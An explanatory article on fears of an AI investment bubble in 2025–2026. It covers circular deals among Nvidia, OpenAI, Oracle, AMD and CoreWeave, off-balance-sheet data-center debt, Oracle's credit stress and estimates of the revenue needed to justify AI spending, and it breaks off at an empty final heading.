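# Fears of an AI bubble in 2025, and what a bust would mean for AI risk

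## The AI investment boom and what counts as a bubble

The AI investment boom is a surge of spending on data centers, computer chips and AI companies that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta account for much of it. *Follow the CAPEX*, by the analyst Fitzgerald (2026), puts their combined capital spending at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier.

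During 2025, investors, central bankers and some heads of AI companies began to say that this spending had run ahead of what AI could earn, and that the boom might be a bubble. People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI took up the question because a collapse in funding could change how fast AI systems improve, who builds them, how much work goes into making them safe and how willing governments are to regulate them. People disagree about whether those changes would reduce or increase the danger overall.

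### Who pays whom

People pay for AI through subscriptions, and businesses pay according to how much they use. Most of this money goes to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Developers need a great deal of computing power, or compute, to train their models and answer users, and they usually rent much of it from cloud companies. The largest cloud companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Smaller ones include CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents out access to them. Cloud companies pay builders, power suppliers and, above all, chipmakers, the largest of which is Nvidia.

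Some companies have more than one role in this chain. Google trains frontier models and also rents out computing power. Nvidia has invested in companies that buy its chips. Critics call this arrangement circular financing, and it was common in the large deals of 2025.

Users pay less than the cloud companies spend, and shareholders and lenders fund the gap. At first the hyperscalers could build with profits from their older businesses, such as advertising, retail and software, but those profits have begun to fall short. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after capital spending, had gone from plus $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion within a year. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had already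 expected companies to turn from their own cash to debt. In *Financing the AI boom*, they expected a fast-growing part of that debt to be private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the bond market.

Part of this debt does not appear in the hyperscalers' accounts. A separate company can borrow the money, build the data center and lease it to the hyperscaler, which then owes rent for years but has taken out no loan. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, also from the Bank for International Settlements, uses the term "shadow borrowing" for obligations that work like debt but are largely off the balance sheet. Private credit funds and insurers supply much of the money, and banks back them with credit lines. A developer such as Anthropic has no older business to draw on, so it depends on investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, in the largest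 stock offering ever.

Each company's income in this chain is another company's spending, so a shortfall at one can hurt the others. On December 4, 2026, after a report that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets, CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and those of the chipmaker Broadcom fell 8.1%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Neither company had announced bad news of its own that day, but investors feared that a customer earning less would order less.

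### Spending, revenue and prices

Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and the chips in them. The four largest spenders planned $720–740 billion of it for 2026, by Fitzgerald's tally. Because the assets last for several years, the gap between that sum and a single year's income is not a loss. Some of the money goes to things other than AI.

Annualized revenue is recent revenue projected over a full year. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualized revenue. This means it was taking in roughly $4.2 billion a month, not that it had earned $50 billion over the year. A growing company's annualized revenue is always higher than what it received over the past year, and if customers leave, it won't receive the projected amount. OpenAI's figure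 had barely changed in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter, which implies a target of more than $60 billion.

A bubble is a period in which asset prices far exceed what the assets can plausibly earn. It can form even around a technology that works very well. Cisco made much of the equipment that carried internet traffic in the 1990s. The equipment worked and the number of internet users kept growing, but Cisco's shares lost more than 80% of their value between March 2000 and October 2002. The company survived, but its share price did not pass its 2000 peak until December 2025.

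The word "plausibly" makes the definition hard to apply, because nobody can observe future earnings. The economist Eugene Fama, a Nobel laureate, objects that people who talk of bubbles offer no way to measure one or to say beforehand when it will end. Evidence about AI shares is mixed. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand for its cloud services still exceeded supply, and revenue at its cloud division had grown 48% in a year. This suggests that data centers are not sitting empty, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the largest customers are AI developers who pay partly with investors' money. Their demand lasts only as long as investors keep funding it.

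*Financing the AI boom*, however, describes share prices that had run far ahead of pricing in debt markets. This gap could also have an innocent explanation. Lenders get back only the loan and interest however well the borrower does, while shareholders share in any spectacular success, so shareholders can reasonably be more excited. Still, the gap shows how much share prices depend on high earnings that have yet to appear.

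A correction is a fall of at least 10% in a share index from its recent peak, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%. Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, entered a correction on November 20, 2026. A bust is a large, lasting fall in both AI share prices and the money available to AI companies. A correction is less serious, since an index can recover from one within months without any company cancelling a data center.

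### The DeepSeek shock

The first real scare was the crash of Monday, January 27, 2025. In late December, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a free large language model (the kind of AI that underlies chatbots). DeepSeek said it had built the model in two months for less than $6 million, using H800s, a reduced-capability version of Nvidia's chips. American companies were spending billions of dollars on the full-strength chips. Over the weekend before the crash, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

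Investors inferred that if a competitive model needs so few chips, the hyperscalers may have ordered far too many. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, which took close to $600 billion off the company's market value, the largest one-day loss any US company had suffered, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Broadcom also fell 17% and Oracle 14%. Nvidia's shares had risen 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024, about ninefold in all, so their price already reflected a great deal of expected growth, and doubt about that growth lowered it sharply.

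Analysts at the investment firm Cantor drew the opposite conclusion from the same news. They thought such progress would leave the industry "wanting more compute, not less", and told clients to buy Nvidia. The argument is that when something useful gets cheaper, people find more uses for it, so total spending on it can rise even as each use costs less. Events have so far favored Cantor's view. Nvidia regained part of its loss the next day and was worth more than $5 trillion by October 2025, and the hyperscalers' spending kept growing. But the argument needs demand to grow faster than costs fall, which it may not always do, and rising spending does not by itself show that the spending isn't excessive.

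Share prices fell that Monday because AI had become cheaper to build. It was the worst day AI investors had yet seen, but it did not reduce the danger from AI, because anyone could now download a capable model, including people who meant to misuse it.

### Four things that "the bubble bursts" can mean

People who predict that the AI bubble will burst may mean any of four events, which often happen together but don't have to.

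When share prices fall, shareholders become poorer at once, and companies raise less by selling new shares. But the chips already installed remain, and a company with large profits can keep building. Chittum reported that Alphabet, Google's parent, had the worst trading day in its history on October 29, 2026, when its shares fell almost 13%. It had just disclosed $51.4 billion of capital spending in a single quarter, and it kept its plan for the year at $195–205 billion.

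**Lending stops.** This would first hurt the companies that build with borrowed money, and it would leave some data centers half finished. According to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, trouble could spread if borrowers can't replace loans that come due, private lenders pull back in a downturn, or creditors call in guarantees. Lending can also tighten for reasons unrelated to AI, and a data center that is profitable at low interest rates may lose money at higher ones. In early December 2026, the US government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years, and traders put the chance that the central bank would raise its interest rate again that month at roughly 95%.

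**A large developer fails.** OpenAI or Anthropic could run out of money even while demand for AI stayed strong, for instance if it promised its suppliers too much and then lost customers to a rival. Its models, researchers and rented chips would still exist, and a competitor or a hyperscaler would probably take over many of them. The total amount of AI research might change little, but control over it would change a good deal, and the safety rules it followed might change too.

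**AI capability stalls.** New models might stop being much better than old ones. This could happen for technical reasons even while money is plentiful. A shortage of money could also cause it, but with a delay, since existing data centers can go on training models. A visible stall would almost certainly lower share prices, because those prices assume further progress. But a fall in share prices isn't necessarily evidence of a stall, as the DeepSeek shock showed.

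### What a bust has to do with AI risk

"AI risk" here means severe harm from advanced AI that is misaligned or misused. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and if it is capable enough, they may be unable to stop it. Misuse means that people use a system for destructive ends, such as carrying out a large cyberattack or making a biological weapon. A crash that wiped out pensions and caused a recession would do real damage, but it is relevant here only insofar as it makes severe harm from AI more or less likely.

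The main claims about that are these:

- A bust would slow dangerous progress, because developers would have less money for compute and the world would have more time to prepare.
- A bust would starve safety work (research, evaluation and policy work meant to prevent severe harm), since much of its money comes from AI companies and from people whose wealth is tied to them.
- A crash would discredit warnings about AI, because the public and politicians would take it as proof that the technology had been hype all along.
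- As long as economic growth leans on AI spending, governments will hesitate to regulate the industry, and they may shield it further if it gets into trouble.
- A market correction would open the way to regulation by weakening the industry's political influence and the argument that rules would spoil a boom.
- A funding squeeze would decide which developers survive, and the survivors might be more careful than the companies they replaced, or less.

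These claims concern different events. The argument about slower progress depends on a loss of funding deep enough to cut the compute used for research, which a bad month on the stock market would not cause. A fall in share prices is enough to shrink a donor's fortune. Warnings could lose credibility after any sufficiently public failure, even if the laboratories kept working as before. Two people who both predict that "the bubble will burst" can therefore disagree about whether that would be good for safety because they have different events in mind.

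As of December 6, 2026, only the fall in share prices has happened, and it has been uneven. The S&P 500 dropped 1.5% on December 4 but still closed 5.6% above its level of two weeks before, while Xinhua reported that Oracle's shares were at their lowest in more than three years. Lenders have become warier of weaker borrowers but are still lending, and no large developer has failed. AI models have kept improving. Microsoft did cut its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion in October, to $170 billion, but said this was because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

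## How the deals among OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and AMD worked

Several of the largest AI deals of 2025 tied the same few companies together as customers, suppliers and shareholders of one another. The companies stated the size of these deals in gigawatts because electrical power limits how many chips a data center can run. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Some of the headline sums came from firm contracts and others were only intentions, a difference that would greatly affect who lost money in a bust.

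### Nvidia's offer to OpenAI

On September 22, 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced a letter of intent with OpenAI, under which OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. In return, Nvidia planned to buy up to $100 billion of OpenAI's shares, in stages as each gigawatt came into use. OpenAI was to start up the first gigawatt in late 2026. A letter of intent usually doesn't bind companies to the main terms, and Nvidia warned in a filing that November that there was "no assurance" of a final agreement.

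Constellation Research calculated that the plan came to $10 billion per gigawatt. Paying in steps protected Nvidia, which would have invested only $20 billion if OpenAI had stopped building after two gigawatts.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. At the lower figure, the sums for one gigawatt are:

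- The data center costs $50 billion. Nvidia receives $35 billion, and the other $15 billion goes to builders, power companies and other suppliers.
- Nvidia invests $10 billion, a fifth of the cost. The remaining $40 billion has to come from OpenAI's customers, other investors or lenders.
- Of the $35 billion that Nvidia receives, $10 billion is its own money and $25 billion is other people's. Nvidia also holds $10 billion of OpenAI shares.

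For all 10 gigawatts, Nvidia would have supplied $100 billion and others $400 billion, so Nvidia's offer looks more like a discount than a purchase of its own chips. A customer who spends $35 billion and gets $10 billion back has paid 29% less in cash and covered the difference with shares. If Nvidia had instead cut its price to $25 billion, its reported sales would have been $10 billion lower. If the OpenAI shares are worth $10 billion, Nvidia sold its chips at full price and made a separate investment, but if they turn out to be worth little, it gave a discount and reported the discounted amount as revenue.

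### One dollar around the loop

OpenAI rents much of its computing power, so the money passes through a cloud company. Suppose Nvidia pays OpenAI a dollar for new shares, and OpenAI pays that dollar to Oracle as rent. Oracle has already bought the chips, largely with borrowed money, and uses the rent to recover what it spent. By Huang's figures, about 70 cents of each dollar spent on the data center went to Nvidia. After the cost of making the chips, Nvidia keeps roughly three quarters of that, or 52 cents, and it still has the OpenAI shares.

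Oracle reports a dollar of revenue and Nvidia reports 70 cents, though nobody outside the loop has paid for any AI. This is legitimate accounting, since each company delivered something real. But adding up these companies' revenue to measure demand for AI counts the investor's dollar as demand, and counts 70 cents of it twice.

OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027, for roughly 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. That is about $13 billion a year per gigawatt, so Nvidia's $10 billion would cover about nine months' rent for one gigawatt. After that, OpenAI would need money from customers or more investors.

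### From investment to guarantee

The letter of intent never became a contract on those terms. In February 2026, Huang said the $100 billion was "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Nvidia instead bought a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, as Tech Times reported in *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

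By July 2026, Nvidia was discussing a different kind of support, a guarantee for an OpenAI data center in Ohio, and it settled the terms in August. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) put the original proposal at as much as $250 billion and the reduced one at less than $120 billion. Nvidia (2026) disclosed a final ceiling of $105 billion in its quarterly filing.

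OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts at the Ohio site from SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank. The site will open in nine phases, each with a 20-year lease. Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. If OpenAI defaults in certain ways, Nvidia must cover defined portions of the rent and power bills. In return, the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. Nvidia's guarantee for each phase generally starts when the lease does, and it ends early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

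Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, described the guarantee as protecting the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent. Nvidia's filing is the better authority. It refers to tenant defaults and lease payments, and by its wording Nvidia guarantees part of the rent.

Nvidia's guarantee is capped at about $25 billion per gigawatt, compared with $10 billion in the original investment plan, but Nvidia pays nothing unless OpenAI defaults. With an investment, Nvidia would have paid cash at the start and could have lost no more than that amount, whereas with the guarantee it would have to pay when OpenAI failed, which is probably also when Nvidia's other sales would be falling.

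### AMD paid in its own shares

In OpenAI's deal with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, the chipmaker offered its own shares to OpenAI instead of receiving OpenAI's. AMD (2025) disclosed that on October 5, 2025 it issued OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million shares, about 10% of the company, at one cent each. A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a fixed price, so the holder can profit if the market price is higher.

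OpenAI has to earn its AMD shares in portions. It earns the first after AMD delivers the first gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and all of them only after OpenAI or its partners have bought six gigawatts of AMD chips. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600. The shares had closed at $164.67 before the announcement, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake*.

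At $600 a share, all 160 million AMD shares under the warrant would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay only $1.6 million for them. At the price before the deal, they were worth about $26 billion. The $96 billion equals $16 billion for each gigawatt of chips bought, more than Nvidia had offered per gigawatt. OpenAI could sell the shares to pay for the chips.

AMD would spend almost no cash on the warrant. Its existing shareholders would bear the cost by owning a smaller fraction of the company. They might not mind, since at $600 a share their own shares would have more than tripled in value. The warrant pays out fully only if the boom continues, so it protects OpenAI poorly in a bust. If AMD's shares fall, OpenAI loses a source of money just as other investors are likely to be pulling back.

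AMD's contract with OpenAI was still in force in late 2026. OpenAI had yet to earn most of its shares, because deliveries were due to start only in the second half of that year. In February 2026, AMD gave Meta a nearly identical warrant, also for 160 million shares and tied to six gigawatts of chips, according to Boardroom Alpha. If both customers earn all their shares, AMD will have given away shares equal to about a fifth of those that existed before the OpenAI deal.

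### CoreWeave and Anthropic

In March 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy up to $11.9 billion of computing power from CoreWeave over five years, and received $350 million of CoreWeave shares. Two extensions that year brought the total to $22.4 billion. Nvidia supplied CoreWeave's chips and owned part of the company. In September 2025, Nvidia also became a buyer, promising to purchase until April 2032 the capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to other customers, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion.

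This promise made CoreWeave a safer borrower, and CoreWeave could use the loans to buy more Nvidia chips. Nvidia later made similar agreements with other cloud companies, and by July 2026 it had committed $36 billion to them. The cloud companies buy Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia agrees to rent computing power from them. If another customer will pay more, they can sell the capacity to that customer instead, which reduces what Nvidia owes. The promise may cost Nvidia very little in a boom, but in a slump Nvidia could have to rent back chips it sold when few others want them. CoreWeave was still growing in November 2026 and was among the first companies to receive Nvidia's newest systems.

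On November 18, 2025, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, which runs on Nvidia chips. Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion, though both could invest less. According to Nvidia (2025), Anthropic would start with one gigawatt of Nvidia systems and had never before run its models on Nvidia's infrastructure.

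If both investors paid in full, their $15 billion would equal half of Anthropic's purchase, so on paper this deal was more circular than the one with OpenAI. It has also held up better. Nvidia reported that Anthropic was expanding on Azure by February 2026, and Anthropic has had a public share price since its stock offering in November 2026. OpenAI has no public share price, so Nvidia has to rely on private transactions to value its stake.

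### Why the critics object

Kathryn Harrigan, a professor at Columbia Business School, says that Nvidia's support makes it harder to tell how much demand there would be without it. Estrada (2026), in *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia's SEC probe puts CFO Colette*, also describes reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, questioned in spring 2026 how the company chose the borrowers it supported and how it valued its guarantees. In November, Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees US companies' accounts, was investigating Nvidia's accounting practices. The exact focus is unclear, and an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing.

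A downturn would also reduce both a supplier's sales and the value of its stakes in customers. If OpenAI cancelled one gigawatt of orders, Nvidia would lose $35 billion in sales on Huang's figures, and the same bad news would lower the value of its $30 billion stake. If OpenAI then stopped paying rent in Ohio, Nvidia would also owe money under the guarantee. Nvidia has its own suppliers to pay, and its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion in July 2026 to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It can cancel or reschedule only some of those orders.

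Critics often compare these deals with vendor financing in the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when makers of network equipment lent money to young phone and internet companies, which spent it on the lenders' equipment. By the end of 2000, the American company Lucent had promised its customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, and the Canadian company Nortel had promised about $3.1 billion.

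| Supplier | Loans and guarantees promised to customers | Revenue over a year | Promises as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, 2000 | $8.1 billion | about $34 billion | 24% |
| Nortel, 2000 | $3.1 billion | about $30 billion | 10% |
| Nvidia, 2026 | $108.5 billion | about $362 billion | 30% |

The Nvidia row includes only guarantees, of which $105 billion is for OpenAI in Ohio and $3.5 billion is for smaller cloud companies. Adding the $36 billion of cloud agreements and the $25 billion that Nvidia had promised to invest in other companies as of July 2026 would raise the share to 47%.

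Lucent's financing of one customer, Winstar, shows how vendor financing can go wrong. Lucent agreed in 1998 to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's purchases. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 owing Lucent about $700 million. A US court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment well before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could report higher sales. The court ordered Lucent to repay $188 million. Lucent's shares fell from $84 in December 1999 to less than $1 in 2002, and Nortel's fell from C$124 to less than C$1 in about two years. Bad loans were only part of the cause of these falls, because customers who paid in cash had also stopped ordering.

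### The defense, and how much of the demand is circular

Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent, which had promised its customers several times what it earned in a year. Nvidia's net income was $59.7 billion in the three months to July 2026, so it could pay the entire Ohio guarantee from two quarters' profit. Those profits depend on the same boom and might be gone by the time Nvidia had to pay. But the guarantee builds up slowly from 2028, and OpenAI could not default on all nine phases before they exist.

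Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers. Aircraft makers help airlines pay for planes, and carmakers run their own lending companies. This makes sense when the supplier understands the product better than a bank does and can find another use for it if the customer fails. AI chips fit this description fairly well while computing power is scarce, but much less well in a glut. Nvidia has also disclosed its larger commitments. Its filing gives the maximum amount of the Ohio guarantee and the events that trigger or end it, so outsiders can make calculations like those above.

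The strongest point in Nvidia's favor is that many of its customers don't need its money. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data center revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Hyperscalers, the largest of which have big businesses outside AI, accounted for $60.1 billion of that, or 56%. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. Revenue from this second group had grown 195% in a year, compared with about 71% for the hyperscalers, which raised the group's share of data center revenue from 31% to 44%. Many companies in the group receive nothing from Nvidia, but it includes the cloud companies that Nvidia supports. The hyperscalers also buy some of their chips to serve OpenAI and Anthropic, so not all of their spending is outside demand.

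Goldman Sachs estimated in late 2025 that circular deals would bring in about 15% of Nvidia's sales the following year. As a rough check, Nvidia's accounts show that it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the six months to July 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025, and had revenue of $177.8 billion. If every dollar invested had come back as chip orders, those orders would have made up 24% of sales. The true share from these investments is surely lower, since companies also spend investors' money on salaries and power. But the calculation leaves out sales that come from guarantees, which can require no investment at all. It seems fair to put the total between a tenth and a quarter of Nvidia's sales, and losing that much would hurt the company badly without destroying it.

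Kress said in November that Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective" about future support. If she means it, some weaker customers will have to find money elsewhere, and most would look to lenders.

### The debt outside the balance sheet

Some of the debt missing from the hyperscalers' balance sheets is future rent on unfinished data centers. A lease counts as debt only once it begins, though the company must disclose it earlier in the notes to its accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that the credit rating agency Moody's had counted $662 billion of such leases at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet by early 2026.

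Private lenders fund some data centers, such as Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta formed a joint company with funds run by Blue Owl, an investment firm. The funds own 80% of it and Meta owns 20%. The deal raised about $27 billion for the site, mostly by selling bonds to large investors. Meta rents the finished data center for an initial term of only four years and can renew. If it leaves early and the site has lost value, Meta has to make up part of the loss. This arrangement keeps much of the debt off Meta's books and leaves it free to move out. Bondholders accept these terms because a very profitable company has promised to cover part of any loss. Oracle has made many more commitments relative to its profits, and it depends on a less reliable customer to meet them.

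### Oracle's bet on one customer

Oracle, which built its business on database software, has much less spare cash than Google or Microsoft. Its $300 billion contract with OpenAI was the largest of the 2025 deals and, unlike Nvidia's letter of intent, was binding. But OpenAI loses money, so its ability to pay Oracle depends on investors continuing to fund it. Oracle must pay its landlords and equipment makers whether or not OpenAI pays.

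Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, puts Oracle's debt at $135 billion, with about $300 billion more in binding leases and equipment contracts. Customers had committed to pay Oracle $664 billion, about 45% of it from OpenAI. Dubitsky is a hostile critic who thinks Oracle's credit rating should be six steps lower, so his forecasts deserve some caution. But his 45% comes to almost exactly $300 billion, which matches OpenAI's known contract with Oracle.

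Oracle's leases also run much longer than its contract with OpenAI. In December 2025, Oracle disclosed $248 billion of lease commitments, mostly with terms of 15 to 19 years, while the OpenAI contract lasts about five. When that contract ends, Oracle will need OpenAI to renew, or other tenants to replace it, for the decade or more left on most of the leases.

The first visible setback came in Abilene, Texas, the flagship site of Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build AI data centers. Oracle (2025) had described a "potential" expansion of 600 megawatts near the site. In March 2026 the companies dropped it after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Oracle called the reports "false and incorrect" and said it had completed the leasing for its full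 4.5 gigawatts, but Tom's Hardware noted that this did not address whether the expansion had been dropped. Sachin Katti, who runs infrastructure at OpenAI, largely confirmed that it had. Digital Today reported him saying that OpenAI had considered expanding in Abilene and decided to put the capacity elsewhere. The $300 billion contract remained in force.

Nvidia helped Meta open talks about leasing the abandoned expansion site. These talks matter more for the pace of AI development than the cancellation does, because as long as other rich companies want computing power, one developer's financial trouble mostly changes who gets the chips. Total capacity would fall only if the other buyers or their lenders also pulled back.

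Lenders have become much less sure of Oracle. In July 2026 the rating agency S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above "junk", the grade for risky borrowers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*). By November an $18 billion loan for an Oracle data center in New Mexico was trading at about 90 cents on the dollar, so some lenders were accepting a loss of about 10% rather than waiting for full repayment.

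Investors can also insure against a default by buying a credit default swap. Its annual price is quoted in basis points, or hundredths of a percent of the insured debt. Insuring Oracle's debt cost less than 60 basis points in late 2025 and 198 in July 2026. The price reached a record 384.87 on December 4, 2026, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. At that price, insuring $10 million of Oracle's bonds for a year costs about $385,000.

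The price gives a rough idea of how likely investors think a default is. The usual assumption is that lenders would recover 40 cents on the dollar in a default, so the insurer would lose 60 cents. A price of 3.85% a year is then fair if the yearly chance of default is 3.85% ÷ 0.6, or about 6.4%, which adds up to roughly 27% over five years. Investors probably expect a lower chance than this, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk.

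Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47% on the same day. The yield is a guide to what new loans would cost Oracle, though it doesn't pay that rate on money it has already borrowed. Borrowing $50 billion for one more gigawatt at 8.47% would mean about $4.2 billion a year in interest, nearly a third of the rent OpenAI pays for a gigawatt. At 5%, the interest would be $2.5 billion. Doubts about whether Oracle can repay its debt therefore make each new data center less profitable, which makes repayment harder.

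A downgrade to junk would make this worse, because many pension funds and insurers limit how much junk debt they hold. Oracle had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of investment-grade US company debt, more than any other company outside finance (Zhao 2026, *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*). Funds that follow the index would have to sell Oracle's bonds if the company dropped out of it. Bloomberg uses the middle rating from S&P, Moody's and Fitch, so one more cut by S&P alone would not force them to sell.

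## Whether AI revenue could pay for the data centers

Oracle's lenders and everyone else who has financed data centers will get their money back only if people and businesses eventually pay enough for AI. In 2025, critics pointed out that the data centers cost far more than AI was bringing in. Defenders of the boom replied that revenue was growing very fast and that the biggest spenders could afford to wait.

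### The gap in 2025

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $250 billion on capital investments in 2024. The growth rates Fitzgerald gives imply that they spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025, an annual rate of more than $450 billion.

OpenAI's numbers looked worse. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had committed to about $1.4 trillion of data center spending over eight years. Spread evenly, that came to $175 billion a year, more than 13 times its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion. Most of the data centers didn't exist yet, so OpenAI could pay less in the early years and had some time to grow. But to take in $175 billion in 2030, it would have to raise its revenue by 68% a year for five years, and spending all of that on computing power would leave nothing for salaries. Altman said he expected hundreds of billions of dollars in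 revenue by 2030.

Companies had a reason to build before the revenue came. According to *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors in 2024 that investing too little was a much greater risk than investing too much. A company can fill spare space later, but it may never win back a market it lost to a rival by building too little. This reasoning can be sensible for each company and still go badly for all of them. If four companies each build enough to serve half the market, together they will have built twice what it needs.

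### Bain's and JPMorgan's estimates

By late 2025, demand for computing power had been growing more than twice as fast as Moore's law (the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). In *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), the consulting firm Bain estimated that if this growth continued, the world would need about 200 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, and building enough to meet that demand would cost about $500 billion a year.

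Bain then estimated that cloud companies can sustainably invest about one dollar for every four they take in. At that ratio, $500 billion of yearly investment requires $2 trillion of yearly revenue, which is more than Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia took in together in 2024. Companies hoped to save money by using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research, and Bain put those savings at about 20% of those budgets. Even if companies reinvested all of the savings and moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud, revenue would still fall $800 billion a year short.

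The one-to-four ratio is the most questionable part of this estimate, because companies in a building boom exceed it by a wide margin. By Fitzgerald's count, capital spending at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, was $51.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue that quarter was only $46 billion, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). By Bain's ratio, AWS would need about $818 billion of revenue a year to sustain that spending, 4.4 times what it was taking in. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, thinks AWS can reach $1 trillion a year within five to ten years, which is roughly the size Bain's ratio requires.

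In November 2025, JPMorgan analysts calculated that the AI industry would need $650 billion of revenue a year to return 10% on the investment they expected through 2030. They compared this to an extra $34.72 a month from every iPhone user, or $180 from every Netflix subscriber, according to OODA Loop's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*. The comparison makes the sum seem less attainable than it is, since businesses would pay much of it. The bank's fund managers, J.P. Morgan Asset Management, called that much revenue possibly feasible but "a high bar".

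The $650 billion figure looks low. In June 2026, JPMorgan raised its estimate of worldwide AI investment through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion, as Fortune (2026) reported. A 10% return on $5.1 trillion is $510 billion a year, which would leave only $140 billion of the $650 billion for electricity, staff and replacing worn-out chips. Either the analysts applied the 10% to a smaller sum, or the industry would need considerably more revenue than they said.

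### The sum for $500 billion of assets

The basic calculation is short:

Required yearly revenue = (yearly depreciation + return on capital) ÷ margin before those costs

Depreciation spreads the price of an asset over the years it is useful. A $30,000 chip that lasts three years costs its owner $10,000 a year. The return on capital is what lenders and shareholders expect for providing the money. The margin is the share of revenue left after paying for electricity, staff, repairs and sales, but before subtracting depreciation and the return on capital.

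The table is based on $500 billion of assets, a 10% return and a 50% margin. The margin is a guess, because few companies publish one for AI alone. The first two rows assume that everything in the data center lasts only as long as the chips. The last two use Google's recent mix of technical investment, about 65% servers and network equipment and 35% buildings, and assume that the buildings last 20 years.

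| What lasts how long | Yearly depreciation | Return on capital | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything lasts 3 years | $167 billion | $50 billion | $433 billion |
| Everything lasts 6 years | $83 billion | $50 billion | $267 billion |
| Chips 3 years, buildings 20 | $117 billion | $50 billion | $334 billion |
| Chips 6 years, buildings 20 | $63 billion | $50 billion | $226 billion |

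The formula slightly overstates the need, because it charges 10% on the full purchase price every year, even after the owner has recovered part of it. If the owner recovers the money in equal yearly payments, as with a mortgage, the first two rows fall to $402 billion and $230 billion. With either method, the assumed life of the chips changes the answer by well over $100 billion a year.

The margin matters as much. At 60%, the revenue needed falls by a sixth, and at 40% it rises by a quarter. AI companies expect their margins to improve as models become cheaper to run. Meta, for example, expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. But competition can force companies to pass those savings on to customers. Lower prices and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million, according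 to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

The same formula helps explain Bain's much larger number. Bain was describing companies that invest $500 billion every year, not once. If everything they buy lasts six years, their depreciation eventually reaches $500 billion a year, and their assets are worth about $1.5 trillion after depreciation. A 10% return on those assets is $150 billion a year. At a 50% margin, the companies would need $1.3 trillion of annual revenue to cover both the depreciation and the return. They would need Bain's $2 trillion if the margin were about a third, which is pessimistic but not absurd.

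### How long AI chips last

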